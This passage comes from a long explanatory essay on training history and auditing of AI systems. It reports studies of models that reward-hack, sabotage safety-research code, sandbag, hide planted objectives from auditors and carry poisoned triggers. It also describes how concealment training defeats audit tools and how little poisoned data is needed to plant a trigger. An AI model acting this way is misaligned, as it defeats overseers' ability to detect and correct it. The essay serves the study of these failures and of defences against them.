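If the trend continued, very large models might agree closely on most text whatever their seed, and path dependence would be low for everyday predictions. But the largest model that Fehlauer and colleagues studied had only 410 million weights, and they compared predictions for only 4,662 tokens of English. The models converged well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but they agreed less on rare words at the end of training than at the beginning. The seed therefore mattered most in rare cases, which anyone concerned about reliability has to consider.

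Later work has mostly confirmed that the stages of training are repeatable. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares three kinds of network, each trained from six random seeds. In every case, the network's predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares three ways of ordering the training text from easier to harder with a random order. All the models went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each. Some of the differences between orders shrank in larger models.

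By contrast, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the places where a safety-trained model's refusals fail depend more on the individual training run than on the data, and that even repeating a run with the same seed hardly reproduces them.

These results are compatible because training can pass through the same stages and reach the same average score in every run, while the exceptions differ between runs. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post doubted that there is a single answer for all of machine learning, and suggested treating path dependence as something developers can choose.

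An experiment on small image networks supports that suggestion. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the random starting weights and measured how much this changed the finished network's accuracy. With plain gradient descent in small steps, every network got at least 99.5 per cent of its training pictures right, but accuracy on new pictures ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 per cent. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. With a well-tuned recipe that used larger steps and kept the weights small, the spread fell to zero.

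The methods that erased the effect of the starting weights are ones developers already use to improve accuracy. That is encouraging, but Das and colleagues changed only the scale of the starting weights and measured only average accuracy. Even when the starting scale no longer affects average accuracy, networks might still classify particular pictures differently, just as the language models answered particular questions differently.

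### The order of the data

Even when nothing in training is random, the finished network can depend on the order of the training data. Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0. Training on source A moves the weight halfway from its current value to 1, and training on source B moves it halfway to −1. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. The final weights have opposite signs because the later source has more influence in each case.

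*Commutator Memory* (2026) gives the general formula for one small step on each source:

*θ*_AB − *θ*_BA ≈ *η*²(*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B)

Here *θ*_AB is the set of weights after training on A and then B, *η* is again the learning rate, *g* is the slope of the loss on each source, and *H* is how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. In the example *η* is 0.5, both values of *H* are 1, *g*_A is −1 and *g*_B is 1, so the formula gives −0.5, which equals −0.25 minus 0.25.

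Researchers then used the formula to tell, from the weights of two trained models, which had seen the two data sources in which order. They were right in 92 per cent of cases across four language models, where guessing would be right in 50 per cent. Weights can therefore keep a record of how they were trained. But the method needs two finished models to compare, the starting model and both data sources, and the trace fades with further training. Someone with only one set of weights could not use it to reconstruct how a company had trained them.

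The order can also affect what a model does later without affecting how it behaves now. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained language model with a billion weights. They then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or discussions of harmful requests and how to correct bad responses to them. This added about 1 per cent to the training the model had already had. Finally, they gave all six copies identical fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here instructions with good answers.

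After that, the copies scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The researchers then gave them all the same further round of training, on pairs of better and worse answers. This training was not meant to affect refusals, but it reduced them. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had read web pages and by 24.0 in the copy that had read safety text. When two copies read the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, only the one that read the safety text last was better protected against this loss.

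A tester who saw the models before the last round of training would have judged them equally good, and for immediate use they were. Their weights already differed, so the result is consistent with the idea that a model's history adds no information once its present state is fully known. The tests didn't measure how the models would respond to more training. A company that plans to adapt a model it has bought might therefore want to know what text the model was last trained on. The effect was close to zero, however, when the final text amounted to only a few hundredths of a per cent of the earlier training.

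### Narrow training with broad effects

The copies in that experiment behaved alike on every test the researchers gave them. In other experiments, a model learns some behaviour on a single task, and researchers then test what else it has learnt along with that behaviour.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were disturbing in this way, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On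 a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a security class. Neither produced the effect, according to the summary of the work in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The classroom examples contained the same kind of faulty code as the original ones, so the code alone can't explain the result. The two sets of examples differed in whether supplying the code amounted to deceiving the user.

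This has at least two possible explanations. Training may have strengthened a general tendency to act like a malicious character, because that was the easiest way to produce the examples. Or it may have worn away the earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for the first explanation in June 2025. They identified an internal pattern, which they linked to a "toxic persona", and could use its activity to predict whether a model would show the effect. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect. Both explanations may be partly true, since safety training could consist largely of keeping such a character inactive.

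Later replications found the effect at very different rates. Edward Turner and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice instead of insecure code, in models with as few as half a billion weights, and reached rates of up to 40 per cent. But when Craig Dickson repeated the insecure-code experiment in late 2025 on nine newer open models, only 0.68 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07 per cent before fine-tuning. The effect seems to be real, but its size depends heavily on the model and the data, so the figure for GPT-4o is not a reliable guide to other systems.

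A tester who sees only the finished model would have a good chance of noticing the problem in GPT-4o. At a rate of 6 per cent, 50 suitable questions would produce at least one bad answer 95 per cent of the time. At Dickson's rate, 50 questions would do so only 29 per cent of the time, and the tester would need about 440 to reach the same confidence. These figures assume that the tester asks about general matters, but a company that bought the model to write programs might test only that. Training records would reveal that the model had learnt from deceptive code, but they are useful as evidence only if people know what such training tends to cause, and before 2025 few people would have thought to look for anything beyond bad code.

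In one variant of the experiment, the misaligned answers appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, so asking the general questions without it would not have revealed the misalignment.

### The same conduct under a different instruction

The classroom result suggested that a developer might change what a model learns from bad examples by changing the instruction that comes with them. In October 2025 two teams published versions of this idea, which they called inoculation prompting.

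Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models on examples in which the assistant always answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these examples teaches a model both habits. When they added an instruction to the examples saying that the assistant always speaks Spanish, then removed it for testing, the model wrote in capitals but mostly in English. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to speak Spanish without being told to. The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the instruction described the assistant as malicious, though the model still learnt to write insecure code.

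Nevan Wichers and colleagues applied the method to programs that cheat. They trained models on solutions that passed the given tests without solving the problem, and included an instruction to write such solutions. When the instruction was then removed, these models cheated less than models trained on the same solutions without it.

The largest test came from Anthropic. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a program measures success. They first gave a model documents describing several such tricks, then trained it by trial and error on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where they knew the tricks would work. One trick was to make the test program exit early with a signal that all the tests had passed.

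The model learnt to cheat, and at about the same point in training its behaviour got worse on tests that had nothing to do with cheating. When the researchers asked it to help write code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts, though nobody had trained it to do so. The standard remedy, further training on ordinary conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it used tools.

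The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model that cheating was acceptable and would help them understand the training tasks. The model cheated just as much, on more than 99 per cent of tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic said it had begun using the method in training Claude.

Two models may cheat on the same tasks at the same rate and still differ greatly in whether they will sabotage other work. An outsider couldn't tell them apart by their behavior on the training tasks, or by a training record that lists the tasks and scores but leaves out a sentence of instructions. An ordinary conversation may not distinguish them either, because the model that had extra conversational training passed that kind of test. The outsider would need to test them on work with tools, or know about the instruction.

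The researchers taught the model about the tricks and picked tasks that would reward them, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. Outsiders can't repeat it exactly, because the model and the tasks belong to Anthropic. Inoculation requires developers to know what bad habit their examples will teach, since they have to describe it in the instruction. An inoculated model still cheats, and it has learnt to misbehave when told that misbehaviour is welcome. Developers who try to train a good character into a model hope for the same kind of spread, from conduct in a limited set of examples to conduct in general.

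### Never learnt, or learnt and suppressed

A model that can't answer a question may never have learnt the answer, or later training may have stopped it from using what it learnt. Developers care about the difference when the knowledge is dangerous, especially if they publish the weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

In *Deep Ignorance*, a study from August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, they first used automatic filters to remove text related to biological weapons from the training data. For comparison, they took models trained on the unfiltered data and applied methods designed to suppress knowledge of biological weapons. They then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on relevant text.

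The filtered models and the models with suppressed knowledge both did poorly on tests of the dangerous knowledge while keeping their other abilities. But the filtered models were much more resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other models could. Suppression seems to leave much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little training can make it available again.

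Here the difference in training history leaves a difference in the finished system that a determined tester can measure. But the tester has to try to bring the dangerous behaviour back, which is expensive and has no natural stopping point, because 20,000 training steps might succeed where 10,000 failed. Someone who has the training data, or a trustworthy account of how the developers filtered it, has another reason to believe that the knowledge was never there.

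O'Brien and colleagues found in tests that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or the model can search for it, and they recommended combining filtering with other protections. The study covers only one subject and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology.

The method suits knowledge that comes from a recognisable set of documents. It would be much harder to keep a model ignorant of deception, since novels, news reports and histories are full of it. A model that had never read about lying would also probably be worse at recognising a lie. Developers may only be able to suppress tendencies of this kind, and a test that found no sign of one would be weaker evidence that it was gone.

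### A preference for owls

Filtering depends on being able to tell which data teaches what. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published an experiment in which this was impossible. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and removed any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

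The researchers call this subliminal learning. The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the one that trains on it is the student. They got a similar result with a teacher that training on insecure code had made misaligned. Even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its data, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the lists didn't contain a message about owls that any reader could learn. A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights *θ*₀, and the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount *δ*. Let *J* describe how the outputs for some input change when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jδ*.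 One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

Δ = *η* · *J*ᵀ*Jδ*

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

*δ* · Δ = *η* · |*Jδ*|²

This can't be negative, because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. So whatever the inputs are, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights partly in the direction the teacher's have moved, or at right angles to it. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small step of gradient descent, the student's step will tend to give the student some of the same trait. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because it then has a different *J*.

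The proof covers only very small steps, and real fine-tuning takes many larger ones, so the proof helps explain the experimental result but does not guarantee it. Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of it to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different traits would have produced different outputs. They found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts used to generate the data, usually suppressed the effect.

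In normal use, a model that likes owls would seem like any other, and few testers would think to ask it about birds. Reading the training data would not reveal the preference either, since the data contains only numbers. It would help to know where the numbers came from, because companies often train new models on the outputs of older ones, and an attacker might do so deliberately to pass on a fault. If testers know which model produced the data, and that it shares an origin with the new model, they can check the new model for faults already found in the older one.

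## Can auditors find hidden faults, and do training records help?

Someone who suspects a hidden fault in a model can question the model, examine its internal activity or search its training data. Researchers compare these approaches using auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask colleagues to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers know what the fault is, so they can score the auditors, which nobody can do with an ordinary commercial model.

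### Four teams and one concealed objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known auditing game in March 2025. Their model had learnt to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not the dish needs it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training in a simplified form on an open model and describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The training began with invented documents that described 52 such flaws. Further training taught the model to write answers that exploited most of them, and to hide this when questioned. The replica also exploited flaws that the later training had never rewarded, so it had learnt something more general than how to exploit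 particular flaws.

Three of the four teams in the original game worked out the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included using interpretability tools, trying to provoke odd answers, and searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective in the time allowed.

Four teams are too few to establish much. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them would have helped more. The data was also unusually informative because it contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, whereas ordinary training records rarely describe what will go wrong.

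Marks and colleagues had found two ways to make their model reveal something about the flaws through its text alone, but both almost always failed on the replica. On the original, getting the model to write the user's next message worked in 1.2 per cent of attempts, and getting it to continue a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour worked in 11.4 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the replica exploited a flaw, but they didn't run an auditing game with the replica, so they don't know whether the feature would have led auditors to the objective.

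### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated auditor solved the 2025 game in 13 per cent of attempts. It often stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

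Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were both key to these successes. Researchers could repeat the attempt many times, so it provides better evidence that each kind of access helps than the human game did. But they had used this game to develop the auditor, and it still involved only one planted fault.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in four models. Two learnt the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. An automated investigator then examined each model with one extra tool at a time, and succeeded if any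 of its ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it in many ways | 51.6% |
| A helper that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

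The last three tools use a second language model to write varied prompts, and none requires access to the weights. Tools that read or alter internal activity helped mainly with models that had learnt from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they lowered the investigator's success rate by three or four percentage points compared with conversation alone. Some tools misled the investigator. For example, models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

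This ranking may partly reflect the investigator's limits. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one interpretability tool found features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

The investigator never saw the training data, but some of the most successful tools appear to have recovered parts of it. Some models had been deliberately trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool made these models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in their training. The investigator could then check how the models treated people from other companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely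 found it through conversation alone.

A later paper, *Introspection Adapters* (2026), trains an add-on that gets models to report what they have learnt. In its tests, an investigator with the add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best tool that uses the model's internal activity. However, AuditBench reports 58 per cent for its own best tool, so the improvement may be very small.

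### Telling sound models from faulty ones

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden fault, so the investigator loses nothing by guessing that there is one. Someone auditing a real model also needs to recognise when it is sound.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that trains a student model on a suspect model's answers and then questions the student. When the prompt forbade students to deny having a hidden goal, an auditor identified at least the topic of the planted behaviour for 61 per cent of them. But when the auditor questioned a model with no planted behaviour under the same prompt, the auditor correctly concluded that there was nothing to find only 49 per cent of the time. Because about half of these audits produced false alarms, an alarm could at most double the odds that a model was faulty, even if the auditor never missed a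 fault. The researchers also used their knowledge of the right answer to choose which version of each student to question, which a real auditor could not do.

False alarms also made auditors lose a game about sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than one is able to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which had learnt to hide some of their ability. The team wrongly classified all three sound models as sandbaggers and missed one of the real ones. When allowed to train the models further, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each. The organisers deliberately made the game hard by giving the sound models harmless oddities that looked suspicious. The game also involved only one team, too few to estimate a detection rate.

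Further training was better for removing the problem than for detecting it. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

Auditors did much better when the faulty models had no training in concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. A researcher using an automated auditor told them apart from two benign models within two hours. The automated auditor's report exposed only one of the three. The auditor had also collected incriminating conversations with the other two, but the scores were averaged over thousands of transcripts, so these conversations made little difference. The researcher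 identified those two models by reading the conversations with the highest scores for bad behaviour.

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can also examine the customers' training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an automated auditor that compares the model before and after fine-tuning and uses the data to decide which attacks to test for. It caught 50 per cent of the harmful jobs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would flag 50 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 21 would be correct. People might be able to check that many alarms, but the auditor would miss the other 50 harmful jobs.

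### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Most of these success rates are for faults that researchers planted, and how they planted them may have made the faults easier to find. This concern goes back at least to the "sleeper agents" study of January 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could predict the models' misbehaviour almost perfectly from their internal activity, but warned that this accuracy might be a side effect of how they had made the models. In the sandbagging game, similar classifiers gave useful signs but also raised false alarms on sound models.

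*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how a behaviour is planted in a model. Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms". The team made 61 of them, using seven training methods and three harmless behaviours, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

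Tools that read internal activity gave very different results from one model to another. One of these tools, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, led to the right answer 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The team then used the models' answers to train new models of a different type. These learnt the same behaviours, but the tool's success rate on them fell to 16.3 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent when the team worked the behaviour into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Natural faults probably develop more like this, during ordinary training.

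No training method consistently made hidden faults the easiest or hardest to find, and the ranking varied with the behaviour and the type of model. The order of the data made little difference, though the team checked this for only one behaviour. The tools worked best when they could compare a model with its earlier version, but someone auditing a commercial model may not have a suitable one.

These models had only about a billion weights, and their behaviours were much simpler than deception. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a good test model should stay as capable as the original, and that its text and internal activity should look natural. According to the paper, both the 2025 auditing game and Szablewski and colleagues' study reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared.

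The value of a clean audit therefore depends on its detection rate, as with the scan that Amodei hopes for. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the earlier example, a clean scan raised the assessor's confidence from 50 to 91 per cent. A clean audit would raise it only to 67 per cent at the higher AuditBench rate and 56 per cent at the lower. Knowing how the model was trained could help the assessor choose between these figures, but nobody has measured the detection rate for faults that arise naturally.

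### Two hundred and fifty documents

Training records can help auditors only if the auditors can recognise the relevant part. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in October 2025 that an attacker may need to alter only a tiny part of the data to plant a fault.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

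Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model here. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of that model's training text. If the number of documents needed does stay constant, a larger corpus is easier to attack because there are more places to plant them.

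In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would supply about one token in 24 million. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus contains 10 billion documents, and someone who read a million of them at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250. They would have to read about 120 million for a 95 per cent chance. Software can scan every document and would probably detect gibberish, but an attacker could use documents that look ordinary.

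The record becomes much more useful once somebody discovers the trigger. A search for the phrase could then find all 250 documents, and the developer could check which other models had trained on them. But a record may contain no visible trace of a fault, as with the lists of numbers that passed on a preference for owls.

Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model trained on trillions of tokens. The planted behaviour was also very simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, they made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

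### When the source code looks clean

Designed software can also inherit a hidden fault from the way it was made. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Suppose an attacker adds a rule to a compiler's source code that makes the compiler insert a secret password that always works whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this rule, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes both rules from the source code. From then on, the source code of the compiler and the password program looks clean, but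 every compiler built with the altered one contains both rules.

The rules are still in the compiled program, so someone who could read all its instructions would find them. In practice, programmers read the source code and trust that the compiled program matches it because of their tools' history.

Reproducible builds provide a way to check this. Developers remove accidental differences, such as the date and time a compiler may write into a file, so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people can then compile the program separately and compare the results. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders altered SolarWinds software while the company's own systems were building it, and thousands of customers installed the result. An independent build from the original source code would not have matched the version those customers installed.

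But if everyone uses the same altered compiler, their files will match and all contain the fault. David Wheeler developed a test for this case. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered and builds are reproducible, the final file should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source code. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to alter both compilers in the same way.

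### Can anyone repeat a training run?

The nearest equivalent for a network would be to rerun the training program with the same data and random seed, and compare the weights. Small rounding errors make this difficult. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors used for training add many numbers in parallel, and the order may vary from run to run. Tiny differences can then grow over many training steps.

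Developers can force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows the computation, but different types of processor may still round differently. In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on three types of processor by calculating with extra precision and recording how borderline numbers were rounded. Their largest model had 117 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading commercial model.

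Repeating a whole run would also take about as much computation as the original. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a check that takes less, in which the developer saves the weights at intervals and a verifier repeats only some of the stretches in between. If the verifier repeats 50 of 1,000 stretches at random, it has about a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch when the developer has falsified 20, but a 5 per cent chance when only one is false. If the repetition isn't exact, the verifier also has to allow for small differences, which may hide a small change to the data. Later researchers found ways to forge records that would pass the original version of this check.

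Outsiders can repeat parts of the training of some open models. Souly and colleagues were able to restart the training of a model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point because the model's developers had published the code, the data and the saved versions. If a company releases only the weights, users can compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm it is the one auditors examined, but the fingerprint contains no information about how the company trained the model.

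Even an exact repetition of training shows only that a given program and dataset produced the weights. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents, the new model would learn the same response to the trigger from them. Reproducible builds have a similar limit, since they can't show that the source code is harmless. But programmers can read source code to work out what a program will do, and nobody can yet work out what a model will do by reading trillions of tokens of training data.

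## Are grown systems more fragile than engineered ones?

One worry about grown systems is that they are fragile, so that a small change in their parts or surroundings makes them fail when an engineered system would keep working.

Nate Soares thinks complicated processes mostly work for reasons that would horrify anyone who saw the details. His example in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) is a program that seems to run smoothly until somebody reads the code and finds decades of hacks and coincidences. He expects trained networks to be like this, in their goals as well as their abilities. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up liking ice cream. Soares predicts that training will likewise leave an AI caring about odd things that happened to go along with a good score.

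In a reply to Soares, a commenter called jdp accused him of treating a network like a Boeing 747, which stops working if someone removes a few parts. According to jdp, networks are less fragile because they are continuous. A slightly different input usually produces a slightly different output, so a network trained on many examples also handles cases between them. And when researchers remove parts of a network, later parts correct the resulting errors without retraining.

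They also disagree about how to interpret strange failures. In early 2023 researchers found that some language models gave bizarre answers when users asked them to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. jdp considers this an ordinary programming mistake. The name had its own token, but the text containing it had been left out of the training data, so training never properly adjusted the numbers that represented it. This seems right, and in 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo showed that developers can find many such tokens by examining the weights.

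But jdp's reply also contains a good example of what Soares fears. jdp trained a model to write text that a second model would approve of. The second model judged the text by answering "yes" or "no", and it was more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained the word "yes". The first model became more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and ended up writing nothing but "yes".

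jdp concedes that the world corrects false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions, but may not correct a mistaken goal. A network could therefore be as robust as jdp believes and still have the strange goals that Soares expects. The CoinRun agent kept its skill at avoiding obstacles after the coin moved, and used it to run past the coin. Robust abilities are no comfort if the goal is wrong.

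### Removing parts

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off attention layers in a language model and measured how much the later layers contributed to its answer. Another layer often compensated for the missing one. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the rest learn to work without them.

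The same experiments suggest one way this could happen. Some late layers normally lower the score of whichever token is ranked highest. If an earlier layer stops supporting that token, the late layers lower its score less, so the score falls by less than expected overall.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much a model compensates for the removal of a single attention head. If a head directly adds 2 units to a token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.8. This self-repair occurs in models of different sizes and families, but it is incomplete. It occurs even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or perceptron layers to compensate for them.

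Part of the repair there happens because the model divides its final activity by a measure of that activity's overall size before choosing a token. Suppose one head contributes 1 to the right answer, everything else contributes 3, and the model divides by 2, giving a score of 2. If the divisor stayed at 2, removing the head would lower the score to 1.5. But if removing the head also lowers the divisor to 1.7, the score is 1.76, so the model recovers about half of the loss.

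jdp is therefore right that networks often tolerate losing parts. But this is weak evidence about their reliability in use, where models rarely lose an attention head but constantly receive new inputs.

The comparison also understates how well a 747 tolerates failures. It has four engines and four separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, so that it can keep flying if one fails. This redundancy protects against separate failures, but not against a single event that disables every system. In August 1985, a badly repaired bulkhead burst on a Japan Airlines 747, and the escaping air destroyed much of the tail, through which all four hydraulic systems ran. The aircraft lost all four at once, and the crash killed 520 people.

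### Inputs chosen to cause failure

jdp also says that language models perform better when researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent words. This probably refers to NEFTune, a method from 2023 that adds noise during fine-tuning but not afterwards. It improved the models' conversational answers, which doesn't show that they cope with noise in use. Even a network that copes well with random noise may fail when somebody chooses the changes.

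Suppose a network scores a picture by multiplying each of its *n* pixel values by a weight and adding the results. The weights all have the same size *m*, but some are positive and some negative. Someone then changes every pixel value by a small amount *ε*:

typical effect of random changes ≈ *ε* · *m* · √*n*

effect of chosen changes = *ε* · *m* · *n*

Random changes to a picture mostly cancel out, but someone who knows the model's weights can choose changes that all push the score the same way. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so chosen changes have nearly 400 times the effect of random ones of the same size.

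Real networks are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this when the changes to the input are small. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made an image network mistake a panda for a gibbon with changes too faint for people to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial.

Even systems with excellent average performance can be fragile. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, although amateurs could beat it. KataGo often failed to detect that a large ring of its own stones was in danger. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learnt the opponent's strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

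Language models still had similar weaknesses in 2025. That October, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original studies had reported almost no successful attacks. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though its experts took about 40 times as long to get around one model's safeguards as those of another released six months earlier. The 2026 finding that refusals fail in different places from one training run to the next suggests a list of one model's weak points won't be enough to protect its successor.

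Designed software is also vulnerable to inputs chosen by an attacker, and a single malformed file can let an intruder take over a computer. But faults in designed software are usually easier to find and fix than faults in grown systems.

### Circuits that nobody designed

Evolved hardware allows a more direct comparison, because engineers design the same kinds of device. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to make a chip distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The chip was a grid of simple cells whose connections he could set with software. He started with 50 random configurations of a 100-cell corner of the grid, tested each on the physical chip, and bred new configurations from the most successful ones.

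After about 4,000 generations, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly, without the clock that designers normally use to synchronize a circuit's signals. When Thompson fixed cells at a constant value to see which mattered, he found a few that affected performance even though no connections linked them to the output, even indirectly. They must have acted through some physical side effect. The same settings worked less well on another part of the chip and on a second chip of the same model. The circuit was reliable across a temperature range of about 10 degrees Celsius, roughly the range in which it had evolved.

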